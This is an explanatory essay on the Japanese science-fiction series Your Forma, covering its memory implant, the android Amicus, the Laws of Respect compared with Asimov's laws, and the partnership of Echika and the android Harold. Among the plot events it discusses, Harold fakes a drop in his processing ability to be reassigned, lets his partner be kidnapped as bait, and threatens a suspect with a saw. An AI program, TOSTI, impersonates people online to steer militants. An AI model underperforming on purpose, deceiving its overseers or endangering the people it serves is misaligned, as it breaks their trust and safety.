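# Your Forma: a human investigator and her android partner

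## What is Your Forma, and what world does it imagine?

*Your Forma* is a Japanese science-fiction crime series written by Mareho Kikuishi and illustrated by Tsubata Nozaki. It follows two partners in Interpol's Electrocrime Investigations Bureau. Echika Hieda is an electronic investigator ("cyber inspector" in the anime's English text), a police officer who enters people's recorded memories to look for evidence. The series is named after the brain implant that records them. Her aide, Harold Lucraft, is an Amicus, a humanoid robot with artificial intelligence. The story began as light novels, which are short illustrated Japanese novels for teenagers and young adults, and later became a manga and a television anime.

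The first book, Kikuishi's debut, won the grand prize at the 27th Dengeki Novel Prize, a contest for unpublished fiction, and the Dengeki Bunko imprint published it in March 2021. Gaffney (2022), in *Your Forma*, points out that it wraps up like a single book, as contest winners tend to, but Kikuishi continued the series. Two more volumes came out in 2021, two in 2022 and one in August 2023, and the seventh followed twenty months later, in April 2025. Yen Press publishes Roman Lempert's English translation, which reached volume 7 in September 2026. Yoshinori Kisaragi's three-volume manga, which ran from 2021 to 2023, adapts only the first novel. Geno Studio's 13-episode anime aired from April 2 to June 25, 2025.

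The novels are not finished. In the volume 7 postscript, Kikuishi describes the characters as entering their final chapter, according to Beneath the Tangles' *Your Forma Volume 7 Light Novel Review* (2026). At least one more book seems likely, though an eighth volume has no release date. It is less clear whether the anime will continue. Its last episode left a murder unsolved, but Sportskeeda found no announcement of a second season after the finale, and *Is Your Forma coming back?*, on the tracking site isitback, still listed no return date in 2026.

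### The implant, and the people without it

The story takes place in an alternate 2023. Its history diverges from ours in 1992, when a pandemic of viral encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, spreads across the world. To treat it, scientists develop a synthetic "smart thread" that goes into the brain and restores lost functions. Silverman explains in *Your Forma Volumes 1-3 Novel Review* that commercial uses soon follow, and that by the time the first novel opens, most people have the thread for reasons largely unrelated to illness. They use it to browse the web, make calls and send messages without touching a device. Some take electronic drugs, which produce a high through the thread.

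Takaharu Ozaki, who directed the anime, sees the implant as quite ordinary. "All they did was put a smartphone in their heads," he told Eisenbeis (2025) in *Finding the Human Heart in a Cyberpunk World*. The business model is also familiar. In the manga, the developer, Rig City, installs the implant for almost nothing, and users put up with heavy advertising laid over what they see, according to Honey's Anime's *Your Forma Vol 1 [Manga] Review*. Echika often has to swipe adverts aside to see where she is going. The implant also tailors news and social media to each user, and Anime UK News' *Your Forma Volume 1 Review* (2022) compares the resulting "bubbles" to those people already live in online.

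The implant's recording function matters most for the plot. The implant stores every sight, sound and emotion its user experiences, according to the publisher's summary in Yen Press' *Your Forma, Vol. 1*. Anyone with an implant who commits or witnesses a crime therefore carries a record of it.

Some people refuse the thread. The series calls them Luddites, and some of them live in protected zones without a network. In the anime, one such zone is the Cotswolds, a rural part of England where, according to SFE's *Your Forma* (2025), most residents are Luddites and the internet is blocked.

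Others never had much of a choice. Bigga, a young woman who becomes the partners' friend, is Sámi, one of the indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia's Kola Peninsula. In the novels, the Sámi are not allowed to use the same technology as everyone else. Many become "biohackers", who learn to fit people with other implants so that they can keep up with Your Forma users. Silverman reads this as a story about class, in which the haves can afford the thread and an Amicus and the have-nots either can't or won't. Price seems a weaker explanation for the implant itself, which is almost free in the manga, and what stops Bigga is that she isn't allowed to have it. She loves her culture but is unhappy with what the world offers her because of it, a conflict that peaks in volume 3, when armed Luddites attack. By volume 4 she is a police consultant.

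### How a Brain Dive works

A Brain Dive is the act of entering another person's recorded memories. It goes roughly like this:

1. The investigator obtains a warrant. When Echika dives into a suspect without one, the Bureau suspends her for a month.
2. She connects herself to the subject by cable. Implant users have ports in the backs of their necks for this kind of access. An aide connects as well.
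3. She moves through the subject's memories, and the emotions stored with them, until she finds something that bears on the case. This is harder than it sounds. Eisenbeis, reviewing the first episode for *The Spring 2025 Anime Preview Guide*, describes Echika wading through the subconscious, coma dreams included, and trying not to let the memories sweep her away.
4. The aide keeps her from going so deep that she loses her sense of self. The manga calls the two roles "diver" and "belayer", the second being the climber's word for the person who holds the rope.

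An aide has to process what the diver sees as fast as the diver sees it. Echika's late father, an engineer who worked on both the implant and the Amicus, ran unethical experiments on her when she was a child. They left her processing information so fast that most aides overload. In volume 1, she and a human partner dive into the victims of a computer virus to trace its source, and the partner passes out. Echika has put so many colleagues in hospital that her department is running short of staff and nobody wants to work with her. She has stopped getting close to partners because she expects to lose them.

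Harold solves the problem because he has no human brain to injure and can process data as quickly as Echika sends it. Only that speed qualifies him for the job, so when he wants to get away from her in volume 6, he fakes a decline in his data processing, and the Bureau reassigns him.

### The Amicus

The Amicus are another product of the pandemic years. They do everything from menial work to keeping people company, and a few, like Harold, work for the police. The public accepts them on the understanding that each one follows the Laws of Respect, three rules that require it to respect humans, obey them and never attack them.

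How easily people can spot an Amicus depends on the version. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, ordinary models in the novels look and speak like humans but behave just robotically enough to tell apart. For the anime, Ozaki's team added a recognition app to the implant, and its display is the only way to tell that a passer-by is a machine, so a Luddite presumably has no way of knowing.

Some people campaign for Amicus rights, and many owners count their own Amicus as family. The Luddites see them as machines that carry out a program. Echika has an implant and works for the police, but at the start of the novels she agrees with the Luddites on this point, and feels more strongly about it than most because her father preferred his Amicus to her.

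Harold is one of three RF Models, with Steve and Marvin, that Novae Robotics built for the British royal family. He is charming and observant, and makes deductions like Sherlock Holmes. Lexie Carter, the scientist who designed the three, gave them a system far more advanced than any other Amicus has, and she says she does not know how they reach their decisions, according to Anime News Network's review of *Your Forma*. After kidnappers took the three from the royal household, Harold ended up in Russia, where a St Petersburg detective, Sozon Chernov, more or less adopted him. A murderer then killed Sozon and, in the anime's telling, made Harold watch, and Harold now wants most of all to find that murderer.

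### The seven volumes

Each novel has its own case and also advances a longer story. In volume 1, a virus is spreading through the implants. Its victims hallucinate a blizzard, and their bodies respond with real hypothermia, which can kill them. Echika and Harold, newly assigned to each other, trace the virus to a man named Elias Taylor, who hid it in an advert so dull that people would scan past it.

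Volume 2 turns to Harold's origins. Someone is assaulting people connected with the RF Models, and Harold and his "brothers" are suspected. In the anime, the attacker is a human, a former Novae Robotics employee whose face and body were the pattern for the three androids. Echika also learns from Lexie a secret about Harold and the Laws of Respect, and decides to keep it.

The secret weighs on her so much that her ability to dive collapses in volume 3. She returns to work as a general investigator and finds Harold on the same case with a new "genius" assistant, according to Crunchyroll's *Your Forma Novel Volume 3*. Both are after E, a hacker who claims to read minds and is followed by militant Luddites and conspiracy theorists. Kikuishi's bibliography for the book includes a work on QAnon. E turns out to be an AI program, and its developer escapes.

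In Yen Press' *Your Forma, Vol. 4*, the police find a dismembered Amicus in a public park. The method resembles that of the "Nightmare of Petersburg", the series of killings in which Sozon died. In the anime, the killer turns out to be Napolov, a police chief who had seemed kind. He is caught when he tries to kill Echika in front of Harold. A Brain Dive afterwards shows that a copycat killed Sozon, and the copycat is still free when the anime ends.

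From here, only the novels continue the story. By volume 5, the secret has driven the partners apart. Their search for the source of a mysterious AI called TOSTI, still unfinished, leads them to Farasha Island, an artificial island off Dubai where researchers test new technology. Nearly everyone there has an Amicus double as part of an experiment called Project EGO, according to Hachette UK's *Your Forma, Vol. 5*. Volume 6 begins with Echika's suspension and Harold's faked decline. They reunite when a man-made virus strikes several investors tied to the Alliance, a secret organisation of powerful people, and the pair realise that someone is manipulating them, according to Yen Press.

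At the start of Volume 7, Lexie has leaked the RF Models' system code to the world. Harold and Steve are in custody, waiting to be scrapped, and the Bureau has arrested Echika on false charges. Its director, Schlosser, belongs to the Alliance and has past failings to cover up. According to the summary in Yen Press' *Your Forma, Vol. 7*, Echika's hopes lie in the friction this causes among the conspirators. Beneath the Tangles ranks the book among the best of the series. Its one complaint is that some of the new characters work rather like a deus ex machina.

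### Why the anime starts with volume 2

The anime covers volumes 2 to 4. Ozaki explained in AnimeTV's *YOUR FORMA Anime* that only volume 1 was out when the producers first approached him, and he wanted to start there. Volumes 2, 3 and 4 came out during production, which made the story more interesting but much too long for 13 episodes. Kazuyuki Fudeyasu, the head writer, suggested starting with volume 2 so they could cover both the partners' relationship and the mystery of the RF Models in a single case. Volume 1 was easier to leave out because the manga had already told its story.

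The staff announced the decision before the premiere, as Cayanan reported in *Your Forma Anime's Promotional Video Reveals More Cast, Opening Song*. Kikuishi, who sat in on the script meetings and some of the voice recordings, publicly welcomed it as a "fresh look" at the pair (Locksley, 2024). Ozaki told Eisenbeis that the team decided what else to cut by asking what was most important in the books, and settled on the connection between Echika and Harold. That answer is slightly odd, because the volume they had dropped is the one in which the two meet.

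## What do the Laws of Respect require, and where do they fail?

The anime explains the laws in a single sentence at the start of its opening sequence, as Beneath the Tangles points out in a review of episode 1. Every Amicus comes "imprinted with the Laws of Respect", in the wording that SFE quotes, and there are three of them:

1. An Amicus has "to respect human beings".
2. It has "to be obedient to human commands".
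3. It has "to never attack a human being".

The official English novels use the same name for the laws, as BookWalker's summary of volume 5 shows. According to Silverman, whoever builds an Amicus has to program it with the laws. The anime's wording doesn't define two important words, "respect" and "attack".

### Who relies on them

The public trusts the Laws of Respect, mostly without thinking about it. In episode 10, the partners meet a chief executive who ordered an Amicus husband from a specialist company and chose his characteristics herself (Cormack, *Your Forma Episode 10*). She presumably never read his code, but she has a general assurance that no Amicus will disobey or hurt her.

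The police rely on the laws too, but they have little confidence in Harold. When someone who looks like an RF Model starts attacking people, Scotland Yard brings Harold to London for questioning. According to Sportskeeda, he is the prime suspect because Marvin is missing and Steve, whom somebody had modified, has already been shut down for attacking a person. The real attacker then attacks Harold's owner, Darya, which clears Harold, but his superiors still want to shut him down. Echika, Inspector Totoki and Angus, an assistant director at Novae Robotics, talk them out of it. It helps that Echika needs him for her Brain Dives.

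Novae has the most at stake because it built the RF Models and has to vouch for them. Its experts say an attack by an Amicus is impossible, but Steve's case shows that this can only be true if nobody has tampered with the Amicus.

### How they differ from Asimov's laws

The Laws of Respect are modeled on the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 short story "Runaround". Cormack calls the two sets "extremely similar" in *Your Forma Episodes 1-3*, but they differ enough to affect who survives.

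| | Laws of Respect | Asimov's Three Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Harming a human | An Amicus must never attack one | First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being" |
| Failing to help | No rule | First Law: nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" |
| Orders | An Amicus must obey | Second Law: a robot must obey, unless the order conflicts with the First Law |
| Protecting itself | No rule | Third Law: a robot must do so, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law |
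| Respect | An Amicus must respect humans | No rule |
| Which law wins | Not stated | The First, then the Second, then the Third |

The meanings of "attack" and "injure" only partly overlap. An Amicus that carelessly drops a piano on someone has injured them without attacking them. One that pins a man's arms to his sides has arguably attacked him, even if he is unhurt. So the ban on attacking humans may fail to prevent accidents while forbidding harmless restraint.

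The missing inaction clause is the bigger change. Asimov said he included that clause because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough with the lines "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". Clough was mocking people who keep the letter of a commandment and let others die. The Laws of Respect, as worded in the anime, are quite close to the rule he was mocking.

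Asimov also tried taking the clause out. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people work near low levels of radiation that are safe for them for a limited time but ruin a robot's brain. The robots keep rushing in to rescue humans who are in no danger, and destroy themselves. The solution is to give some robots a shortened First Law that only forbids harming a human. This stops the rescues but opens a loophole. A robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Letting go was harmless because the robot could still catch the weight, and failing to catch it is inaction, which the shortened law allows.

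The lack of a ranking matters less than one might expect. If a man orders an Amicus to hit his neighbour, the second law requires it to obey and the third forbids it to attack. The ban on attacking presumably prevails, because the third law uses the strong word "never". If the man instead orders the Amicus to stay where it is while he does the hitting, Asimov's robot would have to ignore him, because obeying would let a human come to harm. The Amicus would have to obey, because standing still attacks nobody. Its laws don't conflict in this case, so ranking them wouldn't change the outcome.

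The three laws, as the anime gives them, contain no duty to protect humans. The duty of respect could be read to include one, on the grounds that nobody who respects a person stands by while they die. Even then, it would cover the attacker as well as the victim, and the Amicus would have no way to choose between them. Honey's Anime describes the Harold of the manga as "bound to protect humans at all costs", but the same review mentions Asimov's laws, so this description may come from Asimov's First Law rather than Harold's own laws.

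### The murder of Sozon

Sozon's death, which the anime takes from volume 4 of the novels, is the hardest case for these rules. The anime's version, as Cormack recounts it in *Your Forma Episode 9*, begins earlier, when the RF Models' kidnappers sold them at auction. Harold's new owner seems to have been a murderer. Harold could not testify against him, but he also could not refuse when the police wanted his memories as evidence. Presumably Harold's obedience to the laws explains both, first protecting the owner and then exposing him.

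Sozon took Harold in, and two years later they were hunting a serial killer who targeted people sympathetic to Amicus. One night Sozon did not come home. Harold traced him to a secluded house and went through a trapdoor into the basement without calling for backup. He found Sozon gagged and strapped to a chair, trying to warn him. The killer surprised Harold, tied him to a post and gagged him too. Sozon was conscious while the killer cut him apart with a chainsaw and made Harold watch.

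Suppose for a moment that there were no ropes, and that the laws held Harold completely. The killer would still have been fairly safe from him:

1. To stop someone with a chainsaw, Harold would almost certainly have to use force, either on the person or to get hold of the saw.
2. Using force on the killer is an attack on a human being. The third law makes no exception for a human who is murdering another one.
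3. No rule pushes the other way. Without an inaction clause, Harold breaks no law by letting Sozon die.
4. Harold could still try things that are not attacks, such as running for help or standing in front of Sozon. But the killer is human too, and can order him to stay where he is.
5. Sozon could give the opposite order if he weren't gagged, and the laws don't say whose command counts. If he ordered Harold to attack, the third law would forbid it.

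The ban stops an Amicus from harming either Sozon or his murderer, but it doesn't protect Sozon from the murderer, who isn't an Amicus and doesn't have to follow it.

The laws explain only part of the scene, because Harold is also tied to a post. A human detective tied there could not have saved Sozon, and neither could a robot under Asimov's laws. The ban would have mattered most earlier, when Harold could not fight back against the person tying him up. The ropes also make sense for the killer, because they rule out the peaceful options in step 4 without relying on a robot's obedience.

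Sozon's family splits over whether to blame Harold. In episode 10 his brother welcomes Harold to the house, but his mother, Elena, treats him as a "thing" that failed to protect her son. Cormack finds this understandable but thinks she overlooks the limits that supposedly stopped Harold from harming the killer. Her view of Harold as a thing, which could not have made a wrong choice, is also hard to reconcile with her blame, since she seems to have expected him to follow a duty to rescue that nobody gave him. Harold himself weeps with guilt in the last episode at having failed to protect Sozon, as Cormack reports in *Your Forma Episode 13*.

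SFE calls robots' inability to stop humans from killing other humans a "perverse but plot-convenient effect" of the laws. "Perverse" is fair if the laws exist to keep people alive, but they might be meant only to ensure that no Amicus harms anyone, which is much easier for a manufacturer to guarantee. A robot with a duty to rescue has to work out who is in danger and who is to blame, and it will sometimes get this wrong, like the robots that kept dragging people out of harmless radiation. Asimov's First Law wouldn't give Harold a clear answer in the basement either. If he could stop the killer only by injuring them, he would break the law whether or not he acted. But the law's clause against inaction would at least have obliged him to look for a way to restrain the killer safely.

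The "plot-convenient" charge is harder to dispute. The plot requires Harold to see everything, survive and spend years looking for the culprit, and it requires a killer willing to leave behind a witness with a perfect memory. The laws help with the first requirement. Optical camouflage takes care of the second, since the killer was wearing it and Harold's memories, though the main clue, did not lead to an arrest. Still, Asimov built many of his robot stories on the unwanted results of his own laws, so this kind of convenience has a respectable precedent. Kikuishi also uses it more than once, since a later killer counts on Harold's obedience in the same way.

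### Does it matter whether an Amicus thinks?

When the attacks in London begin, Novae defends the laws by arguing from what an Amicus is, rather than explaining how the laws work. The company insists that "an Amicus only feigns the act of thinking", according to SFE, and that people who hear it talk and watch it act wrongly conclude that it has a soul. It concedes that if the RF Models were truly conscious, nobody could guarantee that they would not hurt people. The experts in episode 1 similarly argue that an Amicus cannot go rogue because it does only what it is programmed to do.

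This may well be right about ordinary Amicus. Cormack gathers from the last episode that they aren't meant to interact with one another when no humans are watching, as one would expect if their social life were a performance for people.

An ordinary Amicus isn't necessarily safe just because it only follows its program, since people can write bad programs or alter good ones. Steve attacked someone after being modified, and the chief executive's husband also turns out to have altered programming. The virus in volume 1 can kill even though it has no thoughts, and a machine that only feigns anger can still injure someone. An ordinary Amicus's safety therefore depends on the rules in its code and on keeping other people out of that code, not on whether it thinks.

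The other half of the argument, that a thinking machine would be unsafe, is also weaker than it sounds. Novae says only that there would be no guarantee of safety. The Bureau has no such guarantee about its human detectives, yet it trusts them with guns. A mind that can choose to break a rule might do so to murder someone or to save Sozon, and an Amicus that cannot depart from its rules will never do either.

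Novae has a point about evidence. If a machine simply runs its program, engineers can in principle inspect the program to find out what it will do. If it makes up its own mind, they have to judge it by its conduct, as they would a person, and a good record is weaker evidence than a proof about the code. This is why the police are uneasy about the RF Models in particular. Cormack attributes the suspicion that the usual limits may not bind them to their more advanced operating system. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is mistaken in the London case, where the attacker is a human being whom the Laws of Respect could not have stopped.

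### Baley and Daneel

SFE also traces the partnership to Asimov. In his novel *The Caves of Steel*, Elijah Baley, a New York police detective who dislikes robots, has to solve a murder with R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot who looks exactly like a man. Baley slowly comes to respect him. Echika likewise dislikes androids when she is partnered with Harold, though her reason is more personal. She also depends on Harold for the Brain Dive, while nothing comparable makes Baley depend on Daneel.

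The larger difference is how much the human partner can take for granted. In Baley's world, the Three Laws are part of the mathematics on which every robot brain depends. A roboticist in the novel, Dr Gerrigel, thinks it would take a century to work out the theory of a brain without them. Baley may find Daneel irritating or hard to read, but he has good reason to believe that Daneel will not hurt him or stand by while someone else does. In Asimov's later books, Daneel goes beyond the Three Laws by adding another that puts humanity as a whole above any single person.

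The Laws of Respect give Echika much less assurance. Even if they worked perfectly, they would not oblige Harold to save her life. In the anime's London case, Lexie tells her that the laws "don't exist", as Cormack reports in *Your Forma Episode 4*.

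## Why do the laws not hold Harold?

Lexie makes this claim near the end of the London case, which fills volume 2 of the novels and the first four episodes of the anime. The police suspect a violent Amicus, but the culprit is human. During the investigation, Echika learns how Lexie built the RF Models, which is the best explanation of why Harold can break the laws.

### What Steve did

The police suspect Harold so quickly because his brother Steve has already been violent. Accounts of Steve's part in volume 1 differ. Anime UK News' *Your Forma Volume 2 Review* calls him "the culprit behind the crimes in the first book", whereas TV Tropes describes the virus as Elias Taylor's scheme. In the forum thread *EP. REVIEW*, novel reader ktarf (2025) says that volume 1 ends with an Amicus attacking a human, and that the attack leads into the London case.

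Most likely Taylor was behind the virus and Steve carried out the attack. Anime UK News also mentions the attack, and its word "culprit" may just mean that Steve helped Taylor. Either way, people start calling for Harold to be shut down in case he does the same.

### The London case

The attacker has Harold's face, which only three Amicus share. Steve is already out of action, so if Harold is innocent, as Echika believes, the obvious suspect is the missing Marvin.

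Then the attacker stabs Darya, Harold's owner. Before she falls into a coma, she sends Harold a message asking him and Echika to dive into her memories. There they see that the attacker has Harold's face and that the knife bears the arms of Elphinstone College, a Cambridge college in the story that gives each graduate such a knife. According to Sportskeeda, this leads them to Lexie, who graduated from the college at 18 and wrote the RF Models' system code alone.

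In episode 2, Lexie has Harold taken out of the room and tells Echika that he was nice at first but later developed a mean streak. The police then find Marvin's destroyed body, which clears him but puts the RF Models off limits for further police work. Over dinner, Harold tells Echika that he hadn't seen Marvin for six years and felt no special bond with him, though he dislikes what someone did to the body. He then pretends to take a call from their chief and lets her leave the restaurant alone. As Harold intended, the attacker kidnaps her, and Harold notes the number plate. The police arrest a man named Aiden Furman, Sportskeeda reports.

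Aiden is the former Novae employee whose looks Lexie copied for the androids, so he could pass for any of them.

After the arrest, a Brain Dive on Aiden yields few clues, though Echika now thinks Lexie was closer to him than she has admitted. By episode 3 Aiden is free again, and after a car chase through the Cotswolds he ties Echika up for the second time.

In episode 4, Aiden tries to put Harold's system code online to show the world how Lexie made Harold. He shoots Lexie in the leg, and she shoots him in the abdomen. Toshiyuki Toyonaga, who voices Aiden, told AnimeTV that where they aimed shows which of them is kinder. Chiwa Saito, who voices Lexie, is sure that Lexie meant to kill him. Aiden dies. Echika wavers between uploading the code and deleting it, then arrests Lexie and keeps the code secret.

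Cormack describes both of Harold's brothers as dead by this point. This could be true of Steve only in the anime, because he is in custody with Harold in volume 7 of the novels.

### How Lexie built the RF Models

An ordinary Amicus follows a program that makes it look as if it is thinking. Lexie wanted the RF Models to think. According to Cormack, she used real human minds as the pattern for her androids, drawing on data that Your Forma implants had been collecting for years on how people think. She called the result "Next-Generation Versatile AI" and kept quiet about the underlying method, a Neural Emulation System. Echika realises that the International Ethics Committee would have Harold shut down if it found out about the system.

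The characters call these minds "black boxes" because people can see what goes in and what comes out but can't follow the steps in between. Even Lexie can't say how Harold gets from a clue to a decision.

It is less clear whether his mind is hard to follow because it is like a human one or because it isn't. Cormack takes the first view, that RF Models are as complex and inscrutable as people, so perhaps the only way to know one is to befriend him. In SFE's account, Aiden and Lexie agree that the RF Models do not think like people. Both could be true, because a system built from data about human thought may produce human behaviour without going through the same steps as a person.

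Kensho Ono's performance as Harold leans towards the second view. Ono told AnimeTV that the staff asked him to play Harold as if he were consciously working out how a human should act. He also thinks Harold differs from people mainly in that his emotions don't linger. That is hard to reconcile with the last episode, where Harold breaks down in tears over Sozon. The episode persuades Cormack that Harold feels exactly what humans feel.

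The question matters because people have long experience judging minds they can't see into, but only human ones. Employers check references, for example, and courts weigh motives. If Harold resembles a person only from the outside, these habits may mislead people about him.

### What does "don't exist" mean?

According to Cormack, Lexie explains that the Laws of Respect don't exist, but ordinary Amicus are too stupid to question them. On this reading, the laws work like a belief, and an ordinary Amicus obeys because it never wonders whether it has to. Harold can question the laws, so he could learn to ignore them.

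TJ_Kat, a viewer in the *EP. REVIEW* thread, suggests a slightly different explanation. An ordinary Amicus does only what its program tells it to do, so it won't attack unless someone programs it to, and it doesn't need a law against attacking. Harold's brain doesn't work that way, so nobody could install the laws in him. Lexie could only teach them to him, as parents teach a child not to hit, and he can decide not to listen.

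TJ_Kat's version fits better with Novae's insistence that ordinary Amicus don't think, since a machine that doesn't think can't believe in a law. It is less reassuring for the public, because if no separate rule prevents an Amicus from attacking, anyone who can rewrite its program can make it attack.

Lexie's claim also casts doubt on the story that somebody had to modify Steve before he could attack a person, since an RF Model wouldn't need modifying. Somebody may still have tampered with him, but the claim gives Novae a motive to prefer that explanation, because tampering would look much better for the company than having given the Queen three androids with no restraints.

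### Is Harold's mind a threat?

Aiden argues that the RF Models may be dangerous because nobody can understand how they think. This shows only that danger is possible. If people can't follow Harold's reasoning, they can't use it to show that he will never hurt anyone or that he plans to. To show that the danger is likely, Aiden would need evidence about what RF Models do. His best evidence is Steve, and discussing Steve would have supported his argument better than attacking people did.

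Aiden's remedy, putting the code online, is also odd. Toyonaga, who finds him easy to sympathise with, told AnimeTV that Aiden wants to keep the black box from being used for evil. But publishing the code would give it to everyone, including people who would love to own an Amicus that can ignore the laws. It would also put Harold in danger, as Lexie's leak does in volume 7 of the novels.

Lexie replies that a strange mind isn't necessarily hostile. That is true, and it answers anyone who wants to destroy Harold merely for being strange. But she also tells Echika that none of the RF Models is a threat to humans (Sportskeeda, 2025). She can't know that, because she has already said she doesn't know how they make decisions, and one of the three has attacked someone.

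Lexie isn't a very reassuring character witness either. When Saito asked the director whether Lexie had any positive feelings for Aiden or for the Amicus she had made, he answered "No." Lexie calls the RF Models her "beloved sons", which Saito suspects means something like "the brilliant result of my hard work". How indifferent Lexie seems while explaining the laws also frightened Saito.

Aiden has the stronger argument, because he only has to show that harm is possible, while Lexie has to rule it out. The last episode supports him on that point, when Harold threatens the unconscious Napolov with an electric saw. But Aiden was worried about thoughts that humans can't comprehend, and Harold's motive is easy to understand. Harold believes that Napolov tortured his partner to death, and plenty of human detectives in crime fiction have picked up a weapon for the same reason.

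Critics connect this to the real "black box problem". Cormack notes that engineers often can't explain how a complex AI produces its responses, and Ozaki told Eisenbeis that he thinks of the robots as basically today's AI. The comparison suits Harold better than an ordinary Amicus, which follows instructions. Like today's chatbots, he learns from human data and puzzles his makers. But researchers have made more progress with real black boxes than Lexie has with hers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside a language model and found, for example, that it picked a rhyme before writing the line leading to it. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So "incomprehensible" is too strong for real systems, although a partial explanation is still far from a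 guarantee. Asking the model for an explanation doesn't solve this, because the answer can be wrong. In Lindsey and colleagues' study, the model's account of how it had added two numbers was the method children learn at school, but it had used a different one.

### Design or trauma?

SFE gives another explanation, that the laws "no longer control" Harold because of his trauma at failing to prevent Sozon's death. If so, the laws controlled him when he was made and stopped doing so later.

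Most of the evidence points to his design instead. The French publisher's summary of volume 3 says that Lexie's design for Harold broke the rules for androids, and that Echika has known this since the RF case. BookWalker's summary of volume 5 says the secret is about "the RF Models' Laws of Respect", so it concerns all three of them, though only Harold watched Sozon die. According to Cormack, the partners finally talk about his lack of programmed "limiters" in the last episode. Grief doesn't usually remove parts of a program, though it can change what someone wants to do.

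Lexie's design gave Harold the ability to hurt the killer years before the murder gave him a motive. SFE is still right that the murder matters. Anime News Network's review of episode 9 says the flashback to it finally explains a protagonist's behaviour and motivations.

Part of the trauma account may still be right. Perhaps Harold believed in the laws until that night, and found out only afterwards, when he started wanting revenge, that they did not bind him. This is a guess, but it would fit Lexie's remark about Amicus that never question the laws. Even then, the trauma would only have made him aware that he was already free of them.

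Sources also disagree about when Lexie reveals the secret. Volume 2 is much more likely than volume 3, where TV Tropes places it. The anime has the revelation in episode 4, at the end of its volume 2 material, and Silverman says volume 2 is where Echika learns "some unsettling truths about Harold from his creator". The French summary also treats the secret as already revealed by the start of volume 3.

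Viewers of the anime can easily lose track of who knows what. In *Your Forma Episode 11*, Cormack wrote that Harold and the audience knew the laws probably didn't apply to him, but that Echika didn't. Two episodes later, Cormack corrected this, explaining that Lexie had told Echika as well and that Echika had been hiding it from Harold.

### E, TOSTI and the other hidden machines

In the London case, a man poses as a machine. In the next case, the apparently human hacker E is really a program called TOSTI. In the anime, the partners discover this by diving into the brother of Raissa Robin, who has replaced Echika as Harold's partner. The brother, a former investigator, is in something like a vegetative state after brain-diving.

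As far as Cormack can tell from the show's explanation, in *Your Forma Episode 8*, TOSTI profiles people's personalities and copies how they act online. That would explain E's reputation as a mind reader, because someone with a good enough profile of you can often tell what you are thinking. It also means that E's militant Luddite followers have been taking their lead from software.

At least three parties have posted as E: TOSTI, Raissa, and Harold, who is an Amicus working for the police. Raissa has been leaking the department's secrets, and her messages as E set off the attacks on the investigators. Harold catches her by posting fake messages of his own. The Laws of Respect wouldn't have helped with any of this, since they apply to Amicus, and TOSTI has no body with which to attack anyone. TOSTI's registered creator, Allan Jack Lascelles, doesn't seem to exist.

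In the last episode, the chief executive's husband, an Amicus, behaves unusually when he talks to Harold. According to Cormack, this is because whoever created TOSTI also altered the husband's programming. The anime leaves open whether he can really love his wife.

The husband poses a different kind of risk from Harold. Harold departs from the laws because he decides for himself, so people who want to predict him have to learn what he cares about. The husband may have no more of a mind than any other Amicus. To predict him, they would have to find the person who rewrote him, and his wife has no reason to suspect that anyone did.

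The Amicus doubles of Project EGO, in volume 5 of the novels, may also be connected with TOSTI. According to BookWalker's summary, TOSTI may come from Farasha Island, where the experiment takes place. The two projects also look related because TOSTI copies people's behaviour online and Project EGO gives them a physical copy.

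## Why does Echika trust Harold, and is the trust convincing?

Echika has more reason than most people to dislike androids. Her father experimented on her and saved his affection for his Amicus, as the androids are called. When the Bureau pairs her with Harold in volume 1, she despises them all, but by the end of volume 2 she is hiding evidence from her superiors to keep him alive. Her change of heart mostly happens in volume 1, which the anime skips.

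### How Harold wins her over

In volume 1, Echika seems cold and emotionless, and Harold gets to know her largely by questioning her. According to Gaffney, he wears her down with questions that are charming, sensitive and manipulative, because he has to get past her defences to get what he wants. He often provokes her just to get a reaction. Gaffney loved Echika but found Harold annoying throughout, though Gaffney accepts that Kikuishi intended this and had a good reason for it. Gaffney also assumes that Harold is a "real" person, and says this lets a reader think he's an asshole.

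The questions seem to work. Echika sorts out her feelings about Amicus while she and Harold solve the case, and by volume 2 she no longer hates them, though Harold still "pushes her buttons", according to Anime UK News. The anime covers this in a few lines of dialogue. Echika says she has resolved her hatred, and Harold admits that he has "said a lot of mean things" to her. He also asks whether she misses her pendant, which has something to do with her sister. Cormack, who hadn't read the novels, didn't know which pendant he meant.

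Echika's job may have helped her trust Harold. She had stopped getting close to partners because she kept putting them in hospital, and Harold is the first one she can't injure.

None of this shows that Harold is honest. A good interrogator can make people feel understood without wishing them well, and another RF Model, Steve, attacks a human in the same book in which Echika comes to like Harold. But at this point she can still rely on the Laws of Respect, as everyone else does.

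### The false report

Echika loses that reassurance during the London case. By the end, she knows that no law stops Harold from hurting people, and that the authorities would shut him down if they learned how Lexie made him.

In the anime, Echika protects Harold by misreporting the motives of Aiden, the attacker, according to SFE. She lies because Aiden wanted to expose how Lexie built the RF Models, and reporting this truthfully would have given Harold away. Aiden is dead by then and can't contradict her.

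A police officer who falsifies a report can expect at least to lose her job. Echika's lie is also unusually easy to expose, because her implant has presumably recorded her conversation with Lexie, and anyone who dived into her memories could find it.

Other people share the risk without knowing it. Inspector Totoki has argued for keeping Harold, Darya owns him, and Bigga is falling for him. All three presumably still believe he can't attack them. Echika also doesn't tell Harold what Lexie told her.

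Echika's best defence for keeping quiet is that Harold hasn't attacked anyone, and that shutting him down would punish him permanently for something he might do. She could have confided in Totoki, but Totoki would then have had to report Harold or join the cover-up. Still, Echika is deciding how much danger everyone around Harold should accept, and she is hardly impartial. In episode 4 she calls him "the first person I've ever wanted to understand" and offers him an "equal partnership", in a scene that Cormack finds almost romantic. The partnership isn't quite equal, because she knows his biggest secret and he doesn't know that she does.

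### Harold's methods

Harold gave Echika a reason to distrust him two episodes earlier, when he let Aiden kidnap her so that he could get a number plate. His job during a Brain Dive is to keep her safe, so this was a serious betrayal even though the plan worked. Lexie's revelation ought to make it look worse, because an Amicus that really had to respect humans presumably wouldn't have done it. Echika seems willing to forgive him anyway.

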